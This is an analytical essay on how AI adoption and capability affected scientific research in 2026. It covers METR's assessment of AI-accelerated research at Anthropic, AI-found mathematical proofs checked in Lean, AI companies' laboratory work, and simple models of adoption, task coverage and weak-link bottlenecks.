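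METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot experiment, comes closer to isolating the effect of capability. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave each person eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone used AI, so the gain came from the newer model and not from wider adoption. However, the pilot tested only one task with an obvious score, and much of research has neither a fixed goal nor a quick way to measure progress.

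### From twelve times the work to twice the progress

Anthropic staff report informally that the company's internal models make them about twelve times as productive, according to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, argues that this figure is compatible with only a doubling of progress, although the two seem hard to reconcile.

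In her argument, models improve through more computing power for training and through better methods. Suppose each had contributed half of the earlier progress. If training power keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because their contribution must rise from half the earlier rate to one and a half times that rate. If methods had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast.

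Researchers improve their methods by having ideas and testing them on computers. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates that the labour gain needed today is around tenfold, close to what the staff report.

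This shows only that the staff's estimate could be right. Cotra stresses that the tenfold figure is very uncertain, and people often overrate what AI does for them. Respondents to METR's (2026) survey of AI use thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated their gains.

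Working faster doesn't add value at the same rate, partly because people do extra work when a task becomes easier. A researcher might have AI make ten charts in an hour when she would once have made two by hand. She makes charts much faster, but the eight extra ones may add very little to her paper.

The work that AI doesn't speed up also limits the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes. Suppose an engineer spends half her time writing code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. A project that took ten days now takes about 5.6, because the other work still takes five, so she works only 1.8 times as fast overall. If Anthropic's researchers gained only that much, Cotra's model implies that AI alone could not have doubled the company's progress.

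Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes much of the acceleration to the computing power used for research. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. METR is confident that the power used to train finished models was not the cause, but this does not rule out the power used to test ideas. After accounting for that additional power, Tadepalli estimates that AI's direct share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

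In Tadepalli's model, which gives labour slightly more weight than computing power, tripling the rate of improvement takes about seven times as much labour if computing power for experiments grows as usual. It takes about four times as much labour if Anthropic also has twice the computing power for experiments that it otherwise would. So the staff could be overestimating their own gain even if METR is right about the pace of progress.

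One could still credit AI with much of the computers' contribution, since the computers would have been less useful without the additional ideas. But either way, the company needs more than enthusiastic users. Its researchers face the same kind of problem as the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey who had backlogs of untested hypotheses, although the company's experiments run on computers and take much less physical work.

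AI's limited capability also still holds back progress. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers reported early signs of such contributions.

### What Anthropic kept secret

Readers can't check METR's main conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it told METR that it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

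The missing material includes estimates of how fast methods are improving and details of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful evidence on what now limits Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding. The public therefore lacks the data that would show whether computing power, ideas or something else is the tightest constraint.

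METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. The agreement between METR and Anthropic makes a large misreading of the data less likely, but it is not independent confirmation, because they relied on much of the same information.

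### Which cases support the adoption argument?

| Field | Speed of uptake | Measured effect | Next limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Routine among specialists within three years | 15 to 40% more research on newly predicted proteins, relative to others, but no clear rise in experiments or early drug tests | Physical work and knowledge of what proteins do |
| Weather and hurricanes | Daily use within two or three years of the first strong models | Path forecasts up to 30% better than the official ones at five days | How much weight forecasters give the model, then measurements and public response |
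| AI research at Anthropic | Staff use new models before release | Models improving about twice as fast | Probably computing power for experiments, harder ideas and AI's need for human help |

Hurricane forecasting supports the adoption argument best. The tool was available and performed better than the official forecast, but forecasters did not make full use of it. The Center had already adopted the model, however, so the problem was how fully forecasters used it. A subsidy for access or a basic course would have done little to change that.

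AlphaFold is weaker evidence for the argument. Better training might have helped more experimenters use the predictions, but the specialists adopted them quickly and still solved about as many structures a year as before. Adoption no longer seems to be the main limit at Anthropic either. More enthusiasm among staff would presumably help little now, but a more capable model or more computers for experiments could help a lot.

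These fields aren't typical of science, because all of them had plenty of data and clear ways to score a model. That helped developers build good tools and gave users a reason to trust them. Without such scores, scientists may be slower to adopt AI that works, or may quickly adopt AI that doesn't. The Hurricane Center can find out within a season whether it trusted a model too little, while a historian who uses AI to interpret an archive may have no comparable test.

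## Can AI make discoveries without scientists adopting it?

AI can contribute to a field even if the scientists in it don't choose to use it, though the adoption argument assumes otherwise. A company can give the field's open problems to a model and publish the answers, much as AI companies already use their models for research on AI itself. This happened repeatedly in mathematics in 2026, sometimes with models that no outside mathematician could use. Mathematicians still had to check the results and work out what they meant.

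### OpenAI and the unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A grid can give more pairs if the unit is longer than the spacing. In a grid with spacing 1, a point has 16 neighbours at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until that distance equals one unit gives about 8n pairs. Erdős took this idea further and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He thought that for large n, the number of pairs would always be less than n to the power 1.01, or to any other fixed power above 1.

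An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a series of increasingly complicated number systems that give many more pairs at the same distance. OpenAI staff were testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems, according to the company's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (2026). The public had no access to the model, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes, so mathematicians could not have adopted it.

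OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and nine of them published a simpler version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI approached because he knew the relevant number theory, wrote that he was soon convinced. Victor Wang thought that checking went smoothly because the argument fits in a few pages and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI had given the model the problem only two weeks earlier, so checking took less than two weeks.

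Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for it as they did on the AI's proof. But they had no reason to look, since most people thought Erdős was right. Litt points out that mathematicians choose a few questions and think about them deeply, while AI companies run their models through whole lists of problems. If Wood and Litt are right, AI mainly contributed attention, which a company can supply without persuading any mathematician to change how they work. Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried to find a counterexample and failed, warns that a finished proof always looks easier than it was to find.

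### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

A polynomial map uses addition and multiplication to turn several numbers into the same number of new ones. The Jacobian conjecture held that if such a map never sends two nearby inputs to the same output, then it never sends any two inputs to the same output, however far apart they are.

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables that breaks this rule. The announcement was a casual post on X, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. It credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*). Other people posted computer-checked confirmations the same day.

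The next day, Terence Tao explained why checking was so quick in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. One calculation shows that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so nearby inputs never give the same output. Then it is enough to check that three points, including (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), all give (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient student could do this by hand. But Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the map, because more than a thousand terms in the determinant would normally have to cancel out for a map of this size.

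A counterexample is often quick to check because a single case settles the question, but checking a proof that something is always true means checking every step, since an error in any of them can invalidate it.

### Hundreds of results in one day

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that an unreleased model had produced almost all the results, each with a single agent working from a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most had no quick test like the one for the Jacobian map.

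The released results were also cheap to produce. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each one took $100 to $1,000 of computing. The model succeeded on around 9% of the about 4,000 problems it tried. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000 with failures included, which is less than a university usually pays to support a doctoral student for a year.

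Checking the papers has taken much longer than in the earlier cases. About 42% came with a computer-checked proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research at this level. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that on 12 November, five weeks after the release, many of the results had still not gone through the standard tests for computer-checked proofs.

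Some of the papers also depend on each other. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. This was a famous open problem, but the proof relies on two other new papers from the same release, and no one had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. A reader who wants to be sure of the result has to check all three.

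### What formal proof checking changes

Mathematicians can avoid much of this reading if they have a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. People still need to read the statement of the theorem to check that it means what they think it means, but they don't need to read the proof.

The largest test so far came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 160 years, determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected spacing. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean and had no readable paper. Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading 50 pages every working day would need about 20 years to read them.

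It took volunteers one day to confirm that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
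- Several separately written programs accepted the proof, in case Lean's own kernel had a bug.

A formal proof does not necessarily verify the written proof that accompanies it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about a result on fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September. They show that the result's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. Someone who reads the written proof is therefore studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

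Writing formal proofs used to be slow work for specialists, but AI now does much of it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that turned the unit distance proof into 14,831 lines of Lean within weeks of its announcement, though it assumed two older theorems without proving them. If this becomes routine, checking whether a proof is correct should depend much less on finding referees.

### AI companies in the laboratory

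Unlike code, a drug has to be tested in a laboratory, so an AI company that wants to discover drugs by itself needs laboratories. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has started its own programmes for diseases that large drug companies consider unprofitable. PrimeTel's *Anthropic is rewriting the rules of drug discovery with Claude Science* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said in July that the company was hiring biologists and building laboratories. The closest comparison is probably Isomorphic Labs, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind co-founded with Alphabet to apply AI to drug discovery.

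AI already does well at an early step, designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. In *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets. Depending on the setup, 22% to 35% of its designs worked, while Anthropic gives 10% to 15% as typical. A specialist usually needs weeks or months for each target.

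But a protein that sticks to its target in a test may still never reach the right organ, or may do harm when it gets there. Manifold Bio, a company that designs medicines for particular tissues, tests how millions of candidates spread through a living body. Anthropic's page on Claude Science describes how Manifold used that product to choose targets for its latest experiments. Manifold, an outside company, adopted the AI and did the physical work, so the usual questions about adoption still apply. *Partnering with Anthropic to supercharge research and help cure disease* (2026) also announced a partnership between Anthropic and the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation.

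Anthropic says Claude can now run experiments as well as plan them (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*). With laboratory robots, an AI system could in principle keep experiments going all night without a biologist present. That would save labour and reduce idle time, but a study of ageing in mice would still have to wait for the mice to age.

Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, has roughly estimated this limit. In an interview at an Anthropic event, he said that experiments in cells, animals and people make up about 60% of the time it takes to develop a drug, and that "we're stuck with" this part (MedCity News, 2026). He thought AI might cut the total from about 12 years to seven or eight. Since 60% of 12 years is a little over seven, he was assuming that AI would remove nearly all of the other 40%.

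An AI company that did its own laboratory research would not have to wait for academic biologists to adopt its tools. To get a drug to patients, though, it would still need people who agree to join trials, hospitals to run them, regulators to approve the drug and doctors to prescribe it.

### When checking is faster than understanding

Tao describes working out why a proof is true as "digesting" it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), he ranked the Riemann proof as the least digested of three new AI-assisted results. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects people to need years to extract its ideas.

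| Result in 2026 | Time to check | Progress on understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | Less than two weeks | Short readable proof at the announcement |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | Same day | Geometric explanation by the next day |
| OpenAI's release, October | Many results still not fully tested after five weeks | Probably years for the whole collection |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | One day | Partial guide within two days, full understanding probably years away |

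The Jacobian result was easy to understand because someone found a simple idea behind it. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics have three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear expression, so three different inputs give the same output. But Tao still had no fully satisfying explanation for one step of the construction.

Mathematicians also did a lot with the unit distance result. In the version by Alon and colleagues, the number of pairs of points at unit distance grows like n to a power only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. Will Sawin raised this excess to 0.014 the same month, in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Because of the renewed interest in the problem, Senger published his unfinished work from 2015 to 2021 as *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026).

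But that one result had nine distinguished mathematicians to explain it. Giving each of the 372 October results nine of its own would take more than 3,300 people. According to a report in The Verge, summarised in Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), mathematicians will need years to make sense of them all.

A result can also be superseded while people are still working to understand it. One of the October papers proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in 199 pages. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human would have won "an instant Fields Medal" for it, according to The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026). Less than seven weeks later, Alpöge's proof settled the full hypothesis. Someone who had spent those weeks studying the October paper might have learned useful methods, but its main theorem was no longer the best available.

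### Are there enough referees?

There is little direct evidence on how AI has affected refereeing in mathematics. The Straits Times reports that mathematicians fear for peer review, and scientists who use LLMs were already posting more preprints before this year's results. But good figures on journal submissions, or on how often referees decline to review, are hard to find.

AI companies have so far mostly bypassed the journals. In June a group of mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration, which warned about results that appear in press releases and blog posts but not in peer-reviewed journals (summarised by noze in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*). In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, the blogger tasmin complains that people post important counterexamples on social media with no intention of writing a paper, and leave other mathematicians "to pick up the pieces". Volunteers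 checked the Riemann proof, but they might not do the same for hundreds of lesser results.

Referees can use AI too. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. One case can't establish how reliable such checks are, and looking for a mistake is easier than certifying that a proof has none. But this case suggests that mathematicians who adopt AI could referee much more than those who don't.

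Scientists may need to adopt AI for it to make discoveries. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Formal checking deals with this when a Lean version exists, but more than half of the October papers had no Lean version.

### Young mathematicians have doubts

If understanding these results takes years, much of the work will fall to people who are now students and postdocs. In October 2026 Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 of them at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before the October release.

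DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) also reports that more than three-quarters said the speed of AI's progress was reducing their motivation. Of those who used AI in their research, more than half disliked using it, yet more than 60% paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic post.

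The 70% figure is easy to read too much into. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that the survey asked whether the probability of staying had changed, so someone who went from 90% sure to 80% sure would count. The survey also began as a questionnaire within one department and spread from there, and worried people were probably more likely to fill it in. The answers reflect how people felt during an alarming few months, and some of those who became less sure of staying will still stay.

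Even so, these answers challenge the view that more adoption is always good. Many young mathematicians had taken up AI quickly, at their own expense and without much enthusiasm. If a large share of them leave, the field will have fewer people to explain the new proofs and later teach them.

### Does a proof count if nobody understands it?

Some mathematicians think the point of mathematics is understanding. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine who explained the unit distance proof, asks of any AI-generated proof whether it has taught us something new about the problem. His answer for that proof was a qualified yes, because it showed that number theory is more relevant to geometry than people had suspected but brought no powerful new geometric tools. Timothy Gowers contrasts it with Guth and Katz's work on a related problem, which introduced methods that mathematicians later used to solve many others.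 If a proof's value lies mostly in such methods, a proof nobody can read is worth much less than the importance of its result suggests.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect mathematicians to spend more of their time interpreting and communicating what AI finds, and less trying to be the first to prove things. They want universities to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations in hiring, because a list of papers is no longer much evidence of ability.

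The opposing view is that a correct result is useful no matter who understands it. Many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without reading Alpöge's proof. AI can also build on results that people haven't understood yet. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the October release cite the one on the weaker version of the hypothesis. A patient who takes a new drug gets the same benefit whether or not anyone knows exactly how it works.

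Each view seems right about a different use of theorems. An engineer or another AI system can often use a theorem knowing only that it is true, so a shortage of readers needn't slow them down. A mathematician deciding which question to ask next usually needs to know why the theorem is true. The need for people to absorb AI's results therefore limits how much human mathematicians gain from them much more than it limits the supply of correct theorems.

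Wider adoption could speed up this human part of the work. Tao used a chatbot to confirm several calculations in his explanation of the Jacobian counterexample. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a readable guide to the Riemann proof that he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini. Two days after the announcement, the guide had reached 265 pages but still depended on thirteen hypotheses that he had yet to prove in readable form.

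## How much would full adoption add, compared with more capable AI?

When few scientists use AI, persuading the rest to use it adds more than improving the tools, but this reverses as adoption spreads. In the long run capability has much more room to grow, since adoption can't go above 100%. In one scenario from Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (Hermle and colleagues, November 2026), every scientist makes full use of present AI, and output is 1.35 to 2.02 times what it was without AI, depending on the field. In another, AI can do all non-physical research, which multiplies output by up to 16 in some fields but only by 3 to 4 in laboratory sciences.

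### A simple calculation

Suppose a scientist spends 40% of her research time on tasks that AI can speed up, and AI makes those tasks three times as fast. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes about 73, with 60 hours for the other tasks and about 13 for the ones AI helps with. Her output is therefore about 1.36 times what it was.

To get the average for a whole field, let a be the share of researchers who use AI, f the task coverage (here 0.4) and s the speed-up on covered tasks (here 3). If a researcher without AI produces 1, average output is:

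(1 − a) + a / (1 − f + f/s)

The first part is the output of the people who don't use AI, and the second is the output of those who do.

If one researcher in ten uses AI, average output is 1.04 times what it would be without AI. Full adoption would raise it to 1.36 times, a gain of 32%. A better AI that covered 70% of research time would make each user 1.88 times as productive as someone without AI, but it would raise the average by only 5%, because nine researchers in ten wouldn't be using it. If half of researchers use AI, full adoption adds 15% and the better AI adds 22%.

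| Share using AI | Average output | Gain from full adoption | Gain from raising coverage to 70% | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.04 | 32% | 5% | 81% |
| 50% | 1.18 | 15% | 22% | 59% |
| 90% | 1.33 | 3% | 35% | 41% |

With these numbers, adoption is the bottleneck until about 42% of researchers use AI, and capability is the bottleneck after that. The threshold depends on how much research time the better AI covers. If it covered only 50%, the threshold would be 73%.

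The kind of improvement matters too. Suppose half of researchers use AI, and a new model does the same tasks as the old one, but instantly. That would raise average output by 13%, which is less than full adoption would add. To gain much more, AI has to help with tasks it couldn't do before.

Full adoption and more capable AI together add more than the sum of their separate gains, because AI that covers more tasks helps every new user more. The same is true in Agrawal and colleagues' model, because better AI widens the range of tasks that scientists with AI expertise can do with it.

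### How many scientists count as users?

Science may already be close to the point where more capable AI would add more than wider adoption, depending on what counts as use. Nearly half of the scientists in Google's survey used AI every day, and 40% of the quantitative social scientists in Lyttelton and colleagues' survey regularly used coding agents by October 2026. Both figures probably overstate adoption.

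The formula can also give different results for different tools in the same field. Most of the social scientists Anthropic surveyed in early 2026 had already tried chatbots, so wider adoption of chatbots could add little. Only a fifth had adopted coding agents, so wider adoption of agents would probably still have added more than a better model.

Capability can also change faster than adoption. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* tests agents on 70 tasks from researchers' own work in five areas of science. The best model on its July 2026 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5, completed 30% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, completed 68%. The score more than doubled in about six weeks, while social scientists' use of coding agents took about seven months to double.

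The benchmark's 70 computer-based tasks can't represent a whole scientific career, so its scores don't measure task coverage. But if coverage rises even a fraction as fast as the scores, an estimate of what adoption is worth will be out of date within months.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that everyone who uses AI uses it for everything it can do. Suppose instead that half of researchers use AI, and that the typical user applies it to only half of the tasks it could speed up. Average output would rise by 10% if existing users started using it for all of those tasks, and by 7% if the other half of researchers started using it for only half of them. Getting existing users to use AI for more tasks can therefore raise output more than adding new users.

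Users and non-users also do different work. Kapoor and Narayanan told the US senators that many of the remaining non-users work on problems where AI doesn't apply. If AI could speed up only 20% of the non-users' research time, going from half to full adoption would add about 7%, not 15%.

Time spent checking AI's work reduces the gain for everyone. In Google's survey, almost half of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time on checking. The scientist in the example saves about 27 hours on a 100-hour project. If she spends a quarter of those 27 hours on checking, her output is 1.25 times what it was instead of 1.36 times.

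AI may also create other work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes a model by Grafström in which AI reduces the effort of tasks it can automate, but increases the amount of work that needs human judgement and adds new tasks such as verification and compliance. In this model, researchers probably end up working more, partly because everyone expects more output once AI is common. The extra work could still raise research productivity if it produces useful results rather than papers nobody needs.

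The formula leaves out absorption. It counts a result as soon as a researcher finishes it, even if the result is one of hundreds of mathematical proofs that nobody has had time to read.

### Weak links

In the formula, the scientist has to do her 60 hours of other work no matter how good AI becomes. Even an AI that did its share instantly would raise her output only to 1.67. Economists call essential steps like these weak links because doing more of the other steps can't make up for them.

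Whether a step is a weak link depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose simulations become 10% cheaper relative to experiments. If the elasticity is 0, a chemist keeps the same mix of the two. If it is 0.5, she runs about 5% more simulations for each experiment, and if it is 1, about 10% more. Below 1, experiments limit her total output however cheap simulations become, while above 1 she could in principle do her research with hardly any experiments.

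Research probably has a mixture of these. A chemist can use simulations to avoid many unpromising experiments, but a drug company can't replace a trial on 300 patients with a longer literature review.

Agrawal and colleagues allow for more substitution than the simple formula does. They multiply a team's productivity at the four stages of research, so doubling it at any one stage doubles the total, however low it is at the others.

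This works partly because they assume that a team always has enough scientists to run the tests it needs. That may not be true in materials science, for example. GNoME, an AI system they describe, examined more than two million possible crystal structures and predicted that 380,000 would be stable. A laboratory making ten a day would need more than a century to make them all. It would gain little from more candidates, but a better way to choose the first hundred could be very valuable.

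AI can also make poor choices. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million simulations to build a model for finding porous materials that can capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics said the materials it picked out did not bind carbon dioxide well, and one wished the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that they had meant to try out new techniques, not to identify materials conclusively.

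Weak links also make failures damaging. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) gives two results from the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model of an economy in which tasks depend on each other. Making tasks worth 1% of GDP ten times as productive raises output by less than 1%, but making the same tasks a tenth as productive immediately cuts output by 68%. The second number depends heavily on the model's assumptions, and people would find ways around such a failure in time. But research has a similar asymmetry. Using AI to clean a dataset ten times as fast saves a few days, but if the AI cleans it wrongly, it can ruin a two-year study.

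### Anthropic's three scenarios

Hermle and colleagues estimated how much AI could raise output in each field. The Korean summary *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* points out that they present the results as scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts.

The first scenario assumes full adoption of present AI. According to *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the researchers used a survey scale with five levels of AI involvement, from none to full automation. They assigned each task a level based on how well AI can do it, and treated the levels as AI taking over 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the task's human hours. Across fields, AI could take over 27% to 52% of the hours in a new project, with a median of 38%.

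In the second scenario, AI takes over 75% of non-physical work, and in the third it takes over all of it. People still do the physical work in both.

| Field | Present AI, fully adopted | 75% of non-physical work automated | All non-physical work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | About 7 | 15 to 16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | Nearly 8 | 15 to 16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
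| Arts | 1.35 | Between the other two scenarios | 15 to 16 |

Chemistry gains little from present AI because chemists spend much of their time on physical work. Arts scholars do very little physical work, but the arts also gain little because they depend on interpretation, which Anthropic's researchers rated as hard for AI. A more capable AI would therefore help the arts much more than chemistry.

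A calculation with the first scenario suggests that all the numbers compare output with that of research done entirely by people. Anthropic assumes that a researcher costs $95 an hour and that AI does an hour of her work for $6. A 100-hour project without AI would then cost $9,500. If AI took over 27 of the hours, the project would cost about $7,100, so the same budget would pay for 1.34 times as many projects. If it took over 52 hours, the budget would pay for 1.95 times as many. These results are close to the 1.35 and 2.02 in the lowest and highest fields.

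Full adoption would therefore add less to today's output than the table suggests, because many scientists already use AI. If half of all statisticians already used it as fully as Anthropic assumes, average output in statistics would be 1.51, and full adoption would add 34%. Under the same assumption for chemists, full adoption would add 17% in chemistry.

### Why the gain stops near 16

The $6 comes from assuming that an AI agent costs $30 an hour to run and needs 12 minutes to do what takes a researcher an hour. Since $95 is about 16 times $6, a research budget spent entirely on AI would buy about 16 times as much work. If AI cost half as much, the limit would double to about 32 times.

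So the factor of 16 is a limit on how much research a fixed budget can buy, not on how fast AI can work. A field with 16 times the output wouldn't necessarily finish any one project 16 times as fast. The field's output could also grow more than 16-fold if someone spent more on it, as OpenAI did when it ran a model on about 4,000 mathematical problems.

Laboratory sciences gain much less because physical work takes up 38% to 41% of research hours in fields such as biomedicine, chemistry and materials science. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them physical work, and AI does the other 60 at a sixteenth of the cost. The total cost falls from the equivalent of 100 hours to 43.75, so the same budget pays for about 2.3 times as many projects. Even free AI would raise this only to 2.5 times.

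Anthropic's figure for these fields is 3 to 4, so its model must let scientists substitute some non-physical work for physical work. The standard formula for this uses p for the physical share of the work and σ for the elasticity of substitution:

output = [p + (1 − p) × 16^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

With σ = 0, this gives the same 2.3 as before. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.4, it gives 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/4)², or about 3.3. An elasticity between roughly 0.4 and 0.7 reproduces the range from 3 to 4. This would require chemists to get more discoveries from each experiment by planning and analysing it better. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured how many more discoveries this can yield when planning takes almost no effort.

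The middle scenario depends even more on substitution. If people still had to do a quarter of the work in computer science without AI's help, and couldn't replace it with other work, output would rise only about 3.4 times. An elasticity of 0.5 would raise this to 5.2. Getting nearly 8 requires assuming that AI also helps with much of the remaining quarter, or that computer scientists can more easily replace it with other work.

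Even a little physical work also lowers the limit substantially once AI does everything else. According to 新智元, physical work takes up about 4% of research hours in most fields. That 4% would reduce the limit from 16 to 10 with no substitution, or to about 13 with an elasticity of 0.5. A gain of 15 or 16 therefore requires a field with almost no physical work. This is believable for statistics but less so for psychology, which Anthropic also puts in this group, because psychologists often have to recruit people and run experiments on them.

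### Is $6 an hour realistic?

The cost assumption allows for little human checking of AI's work. If a scientist spent three minutes checking each hour's worth of AI output, her time would add $4.75 to the $6, and the limit would fall from 16 to about 9. If she spent 15 minutes, it would fall to about 3. AI that could reliably check its own work would avoid much of this cost. Formal proof already makes this possible in parts of mathematics, but few other fields have an equivalent.

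Recent models can save researchers time, but someone still has to do a good deal of checking to find their mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average.

The running costs may also be too low for hard tasks. Snorkel AI lists a cost of about $5,000 for running GPT-6 Astra on its 70 tasks. That is at most $71 per attempt, or about $105 per completed task. If each task would have taken a scientist a full working day, the AI cost up to $13 per hour of human work it replaced, or less than $3 if each would have taken a week.

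An hourly price also leaves out the cost of fitting AI to a task. Lashkari, Li and colleagues argue in *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation* that these fixed costs often determine whether automation is worthwhile. In their model of computer vision, differences in scale account for about 63% of the variation in how well AI competes with people across tasks. A small laboratory can't spread a model's training cost over millions of images, as a large company can.

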